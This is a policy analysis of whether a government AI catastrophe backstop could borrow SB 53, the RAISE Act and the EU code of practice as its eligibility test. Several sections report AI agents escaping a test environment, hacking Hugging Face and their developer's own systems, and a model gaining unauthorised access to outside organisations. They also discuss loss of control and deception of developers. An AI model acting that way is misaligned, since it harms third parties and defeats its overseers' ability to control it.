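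The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, does not seem to have changed these duties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule.

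The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not send requests to every developer, because it had already been talking closely with some. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

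*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

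These cases may show what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover the incidents because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the code promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the lawyers are right, signatories have made promises about internal testing that the Commission cannot enforce. That would be a serious gap for a backstop, which might have to pay for this kind of accident. The gap would also affect more than two companies, since Google reported a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

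None of these accounts, the latest from December 2, describes a fine or a formal finding that a developer broke the rules. But the regulator is new and small. Enforcement had begun only four months earlier, when the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### Signing, filing, following and being found compliant

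Anyone can check the Commission's list to see whether a company has signed. Signing shows that the company intends to use the code to demonstrate compliance, but not that it has assessed any model.

Filing a framework takes more work, but not necessarily much more. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a free template based mainly on the code, with example language and blanks to fill in, though it warns that the template may not fully adhere to the code. The AI Office knows whether a company has filed, but the code has no step in which the office approves the framework. The public may see only a summary or nothing, because companies have to publish a summary only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

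It is harder to establish whether a company has followed its framework. The code requires the company to review the framework at least once a year and to record each failure to follow it, with the reasons. An honest record would be excellent evidence for an insurer, but the code doesn't require the company to publish it or send it to the AI Office unprompted. Companies can also describe their own compliance, though an insurer would have to decide whether to believe them. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave such a description shortly before enforcement began.

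No developer can currently show an official certificate of compliance, because the EU AI Act does not provide one for general-purpose models. Suppose a company signed in 2025, filed a good framework in 2026 and released a new model in March 2027 without the outside evaluation its framework promised. If the AI Office never investigates, the company can tell an insurer that it complies, and no official finding will contradict it. If the office investigates but takes no action, the insurer still won't know whether the regulator was satisfied or just had more urgent cases.

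## The argument for borrowing existing rules

A legislature that wanted to use SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code as its eligibility test could argue as follows:

1. A backstop needs an eligibility test.
2. Writing a new test would be slow, costly and open to lobbying.
3. The three instruments already set duties that the main developers have accepted.
4. Those duties track the risks that the backstop would cover.
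5. Developers can show that they comply.
6. So compliance with the three instruments should be the eligibility test.

Premises 4 and 5 depend on details of scope, self-written standards and proof, which later sections cover. The other premises and the step to the conclusion are easier to judge. Even if all five premises were true, a test made from existing rules could be much worse than a new one, so the argument must also assume that new criteria would not be enough of an improvement to justify the wait.

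### Whether a backstop needs a test

The main challenge to the first premise is Trout's mandatory scheme, because an accurate risk-based fee would make a test largely unnecessary. But Trout acknowledges that existing programmes price risk crudely. Under the U.S. Code, the fee for federal nuclear indemnity is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of a power reactor's thermal capacity, so a reactor with a capacity of 3 million kilowatts pays at most $90,000 a year. This gives an operator a reason to choose a smaller reactor but not to run it more safely. An AI backstop set up in the next few years would probably have a crude fee too, so it would need some other way to keep careless developers out.

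### Speed, lobbying and acceptance

New York's experience supports the claim that new rules take a long time to put in place. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027, about a year and a half later. The 2026 amendment was faster, taking 80 days from introduction to signature, going by the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

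A new test would also need technical components that hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that an OpenAI proposal for governing frontier AI gives far more detail on how to override state laws than on measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess developers.

Avoiding lobbying is a weaker reason to borrow existing rules, because interest groups lobbied over those too. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter and two industry groups as opponents. Three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless it was amended. A backstop that borrows SB 53 would include any concessions these groups won. Once billions of dollars of cover depended on the law, companies would also have a much stronger reason to lobby for changes to it.

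"Accepted" is too strong a word for the state laws. Developers must obey SB 53 whether or not they agree with it, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. Companies have accepted only the EU code, which is voluntary and which Meta declined to sign.

The largest developers already pay to comply with overlapping rules, so an eligibility test based on those rules would probably add little to their costs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that both SB 53 and the EU code require a document describing how the developer manages risk. A company could probably reuse most of the work it did for one to comply with the other.

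### Reactor and launch licences

Congress has used existing safety rules for a public backstop before. In 1957 it added a nuclear indemnity to the commercial reactor licensing system it had created in 1954. Federal law makes insurance a condition of a power reactor's licence and lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also require an indemnity agreement. The standard agreement in federal regulations identifies the licence it covers and requires the operator to maintain its insurance for as long as that licence lasts.

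Before a reactor runs, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews its design and its operator's plans and decides whether that particular plant is safe enough to operate. Any plant whose accident could trigger the indemnity has therefore already passed a government safety review, although Congress did not design the licence to protect an insurance scheme.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission indemnifies only licensees that must carry less than $560 million of financial protection. Large power reactors must carry far more, counting their share of the industry pool, so they are not indemnified. Instead, the law caps their total liability at the amount of that protection. If damage exceeds the cap, Congress reviews the accident and takes whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public.

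Space launches work in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews a launch before licensing it. The licensee must then insure against the "maximum probable loss", which the eCFR defines as the greatest loss reasonably expected from the launch. Above that amount, the government can pay up to $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, under the U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. A licence makes a company eligible for this support but does not guarantee payment, because the government cannot pay for damage that results from the licensee's wilful misconduct.

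Suppose the FAA requires $100 million of insurance and a rocket causes $700 million of damage. The remaining $600 million is well within the limit on government compensation. But the executive branch has to present a plan for paying it to Congress, and the space law blog Ground Based Space Matters (2018) points out in *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* that nothing obliges the government to pay.

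Both precedents support borrowing an existing safety regime. But they borrow a government decision about a particular applicant, and none of the three instruments includes one.

California does not approve developers or models under SB 53. New York's disclosure statement looks more like a licence, because a large developer may not operate in the state without a current one. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the developer must also renew it early if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. But the state can check that a developer has filed the statement without learning how careful the developer is.

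The EU code comes closer in substance to an eligibility standard, because a good reviewer could learn a lot from the framework and Model Report that the AI Office receives. But the office doesn't have to approve either document.

A backstop agency could do the missing review itself, using the documents that developers already produce. But it would then need expert staff and criteria for passing, and borrowing existing rules was supposed to avoid those expenses.

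The nuclear scheme requires a licence, and Trout describes how insurers add their own inspections, safety ratings and accreditation of operators to the government's review. Stetler uses the scheme as a model for AI reinsurance but hopes to avoid "predictive licensing regimes". That may be possible, but a scheme that uses both licensing and insurers' checks is poor evidence for it.

### A test that developers must already pass

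Every large frontier developer must already comply with SB 53, so using compliance as the eligibility test seems to add nothing. Developers that obey the law would have nothing new to do, and violators already face a penalty.

The reactor licence is also redundant as an entry test, since nobody may operate a power reactor without one. It still works because it is hard to get. Redundancy is therefore a problem mainly when the underlying rule is weak or badly enforced.

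The objection also doesn't apply in every case. Companies can lawfully decline to sign the EU code, so requiring them to sign it for eligibility would go beyond their legal obligations. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalties under the state laws, so losing cover could be the first real financial consequence of breaking them.

For large developers, the usual reply is that losing cover can cost more than the fine. Suppose a backstop covers a $10 billion layer of one developer's losses, and that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that uses up the whole layer. The expected claims are:

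$10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million a year

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people. On these invented numbers, a year of cover is worth ten times the maximum fine for one violation.

This comparison understates the difference in one respect, because it sets an average against the maximum fine. If the attorney general catches one violation in ten and imposes the maximum fine each time, the expected fine is only $100,000 per violation. After a $10 billion catastrophe, investigators would look much harder at whether the developer had complied.

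The cover could also be worth far more than its expected claims, because investors charge extra to take on the risk of rare disasters. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers, whose buyers would earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. The article estimates that developers would have to pay five to seven times the expected loss. At that rate, the $10 billion layer would cost $50 million to $70 million a year. Developers probably couldn't buy that much cover at any price, since the article forecasts an initial market of at most $500 million, a twentieth of the layer.

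A developer without cover might also lose business. CSIS notes that companies routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. One large contract could be worth more than $10 million.

Other omissions weaken the threat, most importantly the price of the backstop. If the government charges a fair fee of $10 million a year, a developer that loses its cover also stops paying the fee, so on average it loses nothing. The simple comparison with the fine therefore works only if the cover is free or heavily subsidised. The developer would still lose protection against a ruinous bill, which may matter a great deal to its investors.

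A developer also has less reason to fear losing the cover if a large claim would bankrupt it. Suppose it would have only $2 billion left after paying its share of the lower layers. Without the backstop, it could pay at most $2 billion of the $10 billion, so the cover saves it only $2 million a year on average. The other $8 million of annual value goes to victims.

Managers may also respond less to a 1-in-1,000 chance than its expected cost would predict. Trout cites research that young organisations systematically neglect unlikely but severe risks. And a government that would help the victims anyway might find it hard to refuse payment just because a report was late.

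The reply is also much weaker for the EU code, because fines under the AI Act are much larger. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, and even a 1-in-60 chance of it has an expected cost of €10 million. Cover of the size in this example would strengthen the incentive to obey the two state laws far more than the incentive to obey the AI Act.

### The case for new criteria

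The best reason to write new criteria is that the government can ask for something in return for a backstop, as Trout and colleagues suggest. If it asks only for compliance with existing law, developers get the cover for doing what they already have to do. California had to choose duties that it could impose on every frontier developer. A government offering $10 billion of cover could ask for more, such as the right to inspect a developer's systems or to see the results of outside tests.

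New criteria could also measure how safe a system is, which neither state law does. Trout and colleagues give the example of testing whether a car can stop within a set distance, rather than checking that it has brakes. The equivalent for AI is to count how many standard attacks get past a system's safeguards, rather than checking that it has safeguards. The results would help the government set a fee as well as decide who gets cover. The government could also use its own classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private insurer could run.

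Such tests are already in use. The SAFETY Act of 2002 gives liability protection to antiterrorism technologies that pass government vetting, and CSIS treats it as a precedent for AI. One insurance company sells AI cover only to customers certified under its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires minimum scores in quarterly tests. Trout works for that company and disclosed the conflict of interest when comparing AIUC-1 with other standards. AIUC-1 covers businesses that build and use AI agents, so it would need large changes before it could apply to frontier developers.

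Governments may not have to write the technical details themselves. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 under which the state sets safety goals and up to five licensed private bodies work out how to test for them. The pilot begins in July 2027, and businesses that pass get some help in court if they are sued. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the reasoning behind such schemes is that private verifiers are closer to the technology than legislators and can update their standards faster. The law professor Gabriel Weil, cited by CSIS, objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A backstop agency could avoid much of this problem by assigning verifiers to developers.

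Deciding what the criteria should require is harder. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers often lacked good evidence about which security measures worked, even for familiar ones like firewalls, and they expect the problem to be worse for AI. Trout and colleagues warn that a legislature could lock in a standard that is unrelated to risk or easy for companies to game. A demanding attack test might become trivial within months. These problems are serious, but existing rules don't solve them either, because they mostly leave the choice of safeguards to the developer.

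Cost may be the better argument for borrowing existing rules. A bipartisan draft bill released in Congress in June 2026 would have given $100 million a year to the federal centre that was to license AI verifiers. If five developers each had the cover in the invented example, their expected claims would total $50 million a year. A review with the same budget as the centre would therefore cost more than it saved the backstop, even if it prevented every one of those accidents. The extra cost could be justified only by preventing deaths and losses that the backstop doesn't cover. But nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a total loss is closer to the example's 1 in 1,000 or to 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, expected claims would be $500 million a year, five times the cost of the review.

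## Which developers, models and losses the rules reach

A legislature that used SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as its eligibility test would also adopt their scope. The case for doing so depends on whether their duties match the risks a backstop would cover, and therefore on which models, companies and harms those duties reach.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
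| Models | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| Companies | Most duties start above $500 million in revenue | No revenue line |
| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights, society or the EU market, with no fixed figure |

### Computing power

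The state laws count the computing operations used in the original training run and in everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scored attempts at tasks. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The model is therefore a frontier model, even though neither stage alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

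The EU's compute threshold is more flexible than the states'. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The state laws allow neither, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it is.

When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick predicted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross the law's threshold of 10^26 operations as computing technology advanced and investment continued. But companies have also learned to train strong models with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that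 year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Anthropic therefore seems to count training the way SB 53 does, and most of the year's Claude models are probably not frontier models under the law. A commenter on the post guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, are above the law's threshold and that several Opus models are below it.

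Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has ever trained a model above the threshold, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one and the status never expires. The statement that "most" of its models were below the threshold implies that some were not. As a large frontier developer, Anthropic therefore has the company-level duties, such as having a framework and registering in New York.

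Its other main duties depend on the model. The framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and incident reports have to cover only the company's frontier models. California encourages incident reports for other general-purpose models but doesn't require them.

Suppose a large developer releases a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and is better at hacking than any of the developer's frontier models. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to assess that model's catastrophic risks or publish anything about it. If the model caused a $20 billion loss, the developer could truthfully tell a backstop agency that it had complied with SB 53. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold.

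The EU's threshold will have the same problem later if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 7 × 10^25 in 2027, which is below the states' threshold, and about 7 × 10^24 in 2029, which is below the EU's. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower would last about two years longer.

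### Revenue

The $500 million threshold applies to the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, excluding money from investors. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations in early 2027, and has revenue of $100 million that year and $800 million in 2028. It stays below the threshold throughout 2028 because the laws use its 2027 revenue. It becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029, when its model may have been on sale for well over a year. Until then, the laws don't require it to have a framework or assess catastrophic risk.

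The state laws treat smaller developers more lightly. This is a reasonable way to spare them paperwork, but it suits a backstop badly because these developers are often the least able to pay for losses. A company with $200 million in assets could pay at most 2 percent of a $10 billion loss, leaving victims or the government to bear the rest. California's legislature recognized part of this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

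The EU has no such line. Article 55 would apply to the start-up as soon as it put its model on the EU market.

New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A model developed, deployed and operated entirely elsewhere could therefore cause losses across the rest of the country without its developer having any obligations under the law. The law also exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI.

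### Catastrophic risk and insured losses

Both state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risk, which involves a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
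- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be foreseeable and material. This is a sensible limit on what a state can require of a developer, but a backstop exists partly to cover disasters nobody foresaw. The laws also exclude risks from information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

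In New York, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, and the California Assembly committee's analysis lists a similar exemption for SB 53. Suppose an AI agent steals $400 million from a bank and the bank's shares lose $5 billion. Only the $400 million counts, so the incident falls short of the $1 billion threshold. The bank's insurers could still face claims over part of the $5 billion if shareholders sue the bank's directors.

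Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible property", which probably includes stolen money and destroyed data. It is less clear whether the definition includes lost income, such as the sales a retailer loses while its systems are down, although cyber insurance often covers this.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader. It covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The market effect can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The table applies both definitions to some large losses, assuming the model is above both thresholds and the developer could have foreseen the harm.

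| Loss | Catastrophic risk in the state laws | Systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acting alone destroys $2 billion of data in a cyberattack | Yes | Yes |
| A gang directs a model through the same attack step by step | No, because people supervise it | Yes |
| A model's dosing mistakes kill 60 patients | No, because a mistake is not a listed crime | Possibly, as a risk to public health |
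| A faulty update costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each | No, unless the fault leads to a listed kind of conduct | Possibly, if the market effect is large enough |
| A developer pays $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims | No | Probably not |

The gang's attack can count under the state laws if the gang starts an agent and leaves it to choose its own targets, but not if the gang supervises the agent closely. That boundary is odd for an insurer, because the victims' claims are the same in both cases.

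The faulty update is the kind of correlated loss that worries private insurers most. Each claim is small, but together they come to $10 billion. Neither state law defines a "single incident", so a court could count one update or 10,000 separate failures. Under the current laws, the count rarely matters, because an ordinary fault isn't one of the kinds they list. It would matter a great deal in a backstop that copied the phrase into its payment rules. The loss would meet the $1 billion minimum if it counted as one incident, but not if it counted as 10,000 incidents of $1 million each.

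The state laws leave out whole kinds of loss, which is a bigger problem than the $1 billion minimum. A large developer can comply fully with them without assessing how likely a faulty update is, for example. The minimum matters less because, in the earlier example of a layered scheme, the government pays nothing until losses exceed $10.5 billion.

Safeguards against catastrophic risk can also prevent some other losses. A company that monitors its models for signs of escape may notice ordinary faults sooner, and strong security protects against many kinds of attack. But tests for bioweapons knowledge are very weak evidence of whether a model will corrupt a customer's accounts. Compliance would be better evidence of care if the backstop covered only the listed kinds of incident, but the correlated claims would then remain with insurers.

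### The hack that California's law missed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation of unreleased models. About 700 of the agents, acting without human direction, also compromised OpenAI's own systems (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. None of the incidents triggered SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

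*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the OpenAI hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording supports this. Agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company look like a loss of control, but the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the accounts of the hack describe neither. The law also lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a kind of catastrophic conduct, but the damage was far below the law's minimum.

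Deception of the developer is the hardest case to decide, because it requires no injury. But it must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to test hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. If the agents did deceive OpenAI, a lawyer could argue that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

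McCandlish instead says the Hugging Face incident escaped regulation because the rules relied solely on a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, according to a paraphrase in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the December statement. Both explanations could be right, though McCandlish also says that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. But a lower threshold alone would probably not have helped, because a hack without injuries or enormous damage does not meet most of the incident definitions, whatever the size of the model.

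Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the hack was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the hack to the AI Office and the public.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the hack under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of testing a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misleading the public about it. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If Bonta is right, a developer can be careless enough for the state to sue it even if it reported everything SB 53 requires. An eligibility test based only on incident reports would miss that carelessness.

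OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face, with no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage required. It would not include attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems alone, although such an attack could be an early warning of a much larger loss.

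### Complying by falling outside the law

Only companies covered by SB 53 can violate it. An eligibility standard that required only that applicants had not violated SB 53 would therefore admit every company the law does not cover, along with the frontier developers that comply with it.

A small developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, does no safety testing and sells access to anyone would pass this test automatically. A large developer that tested its model for months but published its transparency report a day late would fail. The test would also give developers a reason to keep their training compute just below the threshold.

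SB 53 does not exempt makers of downloadable models. Letting others copy a frontier model counts as deploying it, so a maker with enough revenue has the same duties as OpenAI. A maker below the computing threshold has none. People who modify such models are usually outside the law too, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on training. A company could download a frontier model, use a tiny fraction of that computing to remove its safeguards, and still have no violations under SB 53.

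Businesses that only use AI are the largest group the laws don't cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors. If a backstop reinsured ordinary business policies, most of the insured companies would be banks, hospitals, shops and other users of AI. All of them could say they had never violated SB 53, even a hospital that let an untested AI agent prescribe drugs.

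The opposite rule, which requires an applicant to be subject to the law and to comply with it, would exclude every business that only uses AI and every developer below the threshold, however careful. A developer at 9.5 × 10^25 operations could cross the threshold and qualify by running another 10^25 operations of pointless training.

Requiring companies to sign the EU code avoids only part of this problem. A bakery would not pass by accident, because it would have to choose to sign. But companies without any systemic-risk model can sign the safety chapter, so some signatories may have nothing to assess, and their compliance would be no more evidence of care than the bakery's.

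### California's review and other proposals

California expected its definitions to become outdated. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department took public comments until June 2026.

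The factors the department has to consider include whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how complicated the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on computing power is easy for a developer to anticipate, because it usually plans a training run long before starting it. But outsiders would struggle to verify the figures, because laboratories keep them secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic says that outsiders have generally overestimated how much computing power its models needed. A backstop agency would have to demand the figures or trust the developer.

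An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments replaced this power with the yearly review, so any change now has to go through the legislature. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. On the same timetable, a change recommended in January 2027 would apply from about January 2028.

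The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's focus on the most powerful models, but adds that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating the definition of "frontier". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), also treats which companies to cover as a question California must settle as it implements the law.

Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point for SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the change could affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal somewhat more credible, though a lower threshold would still become outdated.

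McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs. A threshold based on ability has an advantage for a backstop, because a model that can break into a power company matters to an insurer however cheaply it was trained. But regulators would have to test the model to know whether the law applied. A developer might not find out whether it was covered until training was over, which conflicts with California's preference for early certainty.

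A legislature could also decide which models to regulate by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on this number and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal concerns how fast laboratories should advance, rather than which models the law should cover. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss would reflect improvements in algorithms. However, as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

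In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This could extend the law to many smaller developers, although businesses that merely use AI might still not be covered.

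The recommendations would also expand incident reporting, which the Department of Technology's review cannot do because it covers only the definitions of models and developers. Even if the legislature accepted a recommendation from the department to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, a hack like the one in July could still go unreported. New York's oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its yearly reports.

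## Standards that developers write for themselves

A developer covered by all three instruments can comply with every one and still take large risks, because it writes most of the standards it has to meet. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the level of safety almost entirely to the developer. The EU code has stricter requirements for how a developer sets that level, but rarely specifies the level itself.

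### Levels and promises

A fire law could require every hotel to have alarms that wake its guests within a minute, or it could require each hotel to publish a fire plan and follow it. Only the alarm law sets a level of safety, because the fire-plan law lets each hotel decide what to put in its plan.

A law can require a company to meet either a minimum safety level set by the law or the level the company has promised. Under the second kind of rule, a company that falls short can comply again by improving its safety or by lowering its promise, and lowering the promise is usually cheaper.

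The state laws mainly require developers to follow standards they write themselves. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, add that the law requires a company to follow the methods it has written down. In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's penalty clause likewise applies to a developer that fails to comply with "its own" framework.

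The EU code goes further, because signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance and hold back a model if they find its risks unacceptable. But two signatories can set very different thresholds for their tiers. Suppose one requires extra safeguards when a model can break into a well-defended network in 50 percent of test runs, and another when it succeeds in 90 percent. If both subtract a safety margin of 25 points, their safeguards start at 25 and 65 percent. A model that succeeds in 60 percent of runs would then need the extra safeguards at only the first company, though both would be following the code.

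The code's security rules come closest to setting a fixed level of protection. Signatories must be able to stop theft by outside groups without state backing, and the code defines the size and budget of such a group. An insurer could test this by hiring a team of the same size and budget to try to break in.

### A strict developer that fails and a vague one that passes

Suppose developer A promises that outside testers will spend 200 hours every month trying to get help with a biological weapon from its best model, and that it will withdraw the model if they succeed. It keeps this promise for eleven months but misses August because the testing company is overbooked. Developer B promises that its managers will "consider catastrophic risks as appropriate" before each release, and they do so in a half-hour meeting.

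If eligibility depends on whether a developer follows its own framework, B passes and A fails, even though A has done 2,200 hours of outside testing and B has done none.

A's lawyers would probably advise it to promise "regular" testing the following year. B would have no reason to change anything. The incentive gets stronger as a framework gets longer. Suppose A's framework has 40 commitments that somebody could check and B's has 5, and each company has a 99 percent chance of keeping any one of them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probabilities of a clean record are:

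A: 0.99^40 ≈ 67 percent

B: 0.99^5 ≈ 95 percent

Developer A would lose its cover about one year in three, and developer B one year in twenty. If a year of cover is worth $10 million, as in the earlier example of a $10 billion layer, developer A would gain about $2.8 million a year by deleting 35 commitments.

A company could delete its promises to test and still run every test. But if a release is running late, it can more easily skip a test it hasn't promised to run, and the government would find no broken promise.

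The government could forgive small failures. This would be fairer to A and give it less reason to cut its framework, but B would still qualify just by holding a meeting.

Developers also face pressure to promise more. Customers and employees may prefer a company with strict commitments, and New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should rule out the vaguest frameworks. A developer might try to satisfy everyone by writing two documents. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, the company also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes as less comprehensive.

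A company can have good reasons to separate its legal duties from its internal policy. But if an eligibility test covered only the compliance document, the company could break its more ambitious promises without losing cover. A court might decide that both documents count, because AGORA's copy of the law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. A backstop agency would want to know whether both count before it paid a claim.

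### How published frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion run from 0 to 100 percent, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The table gives the results for the five companies the study treats as leading developers. The last row is based on the best score that any of the twelve achieved on each criterion.

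| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of each criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

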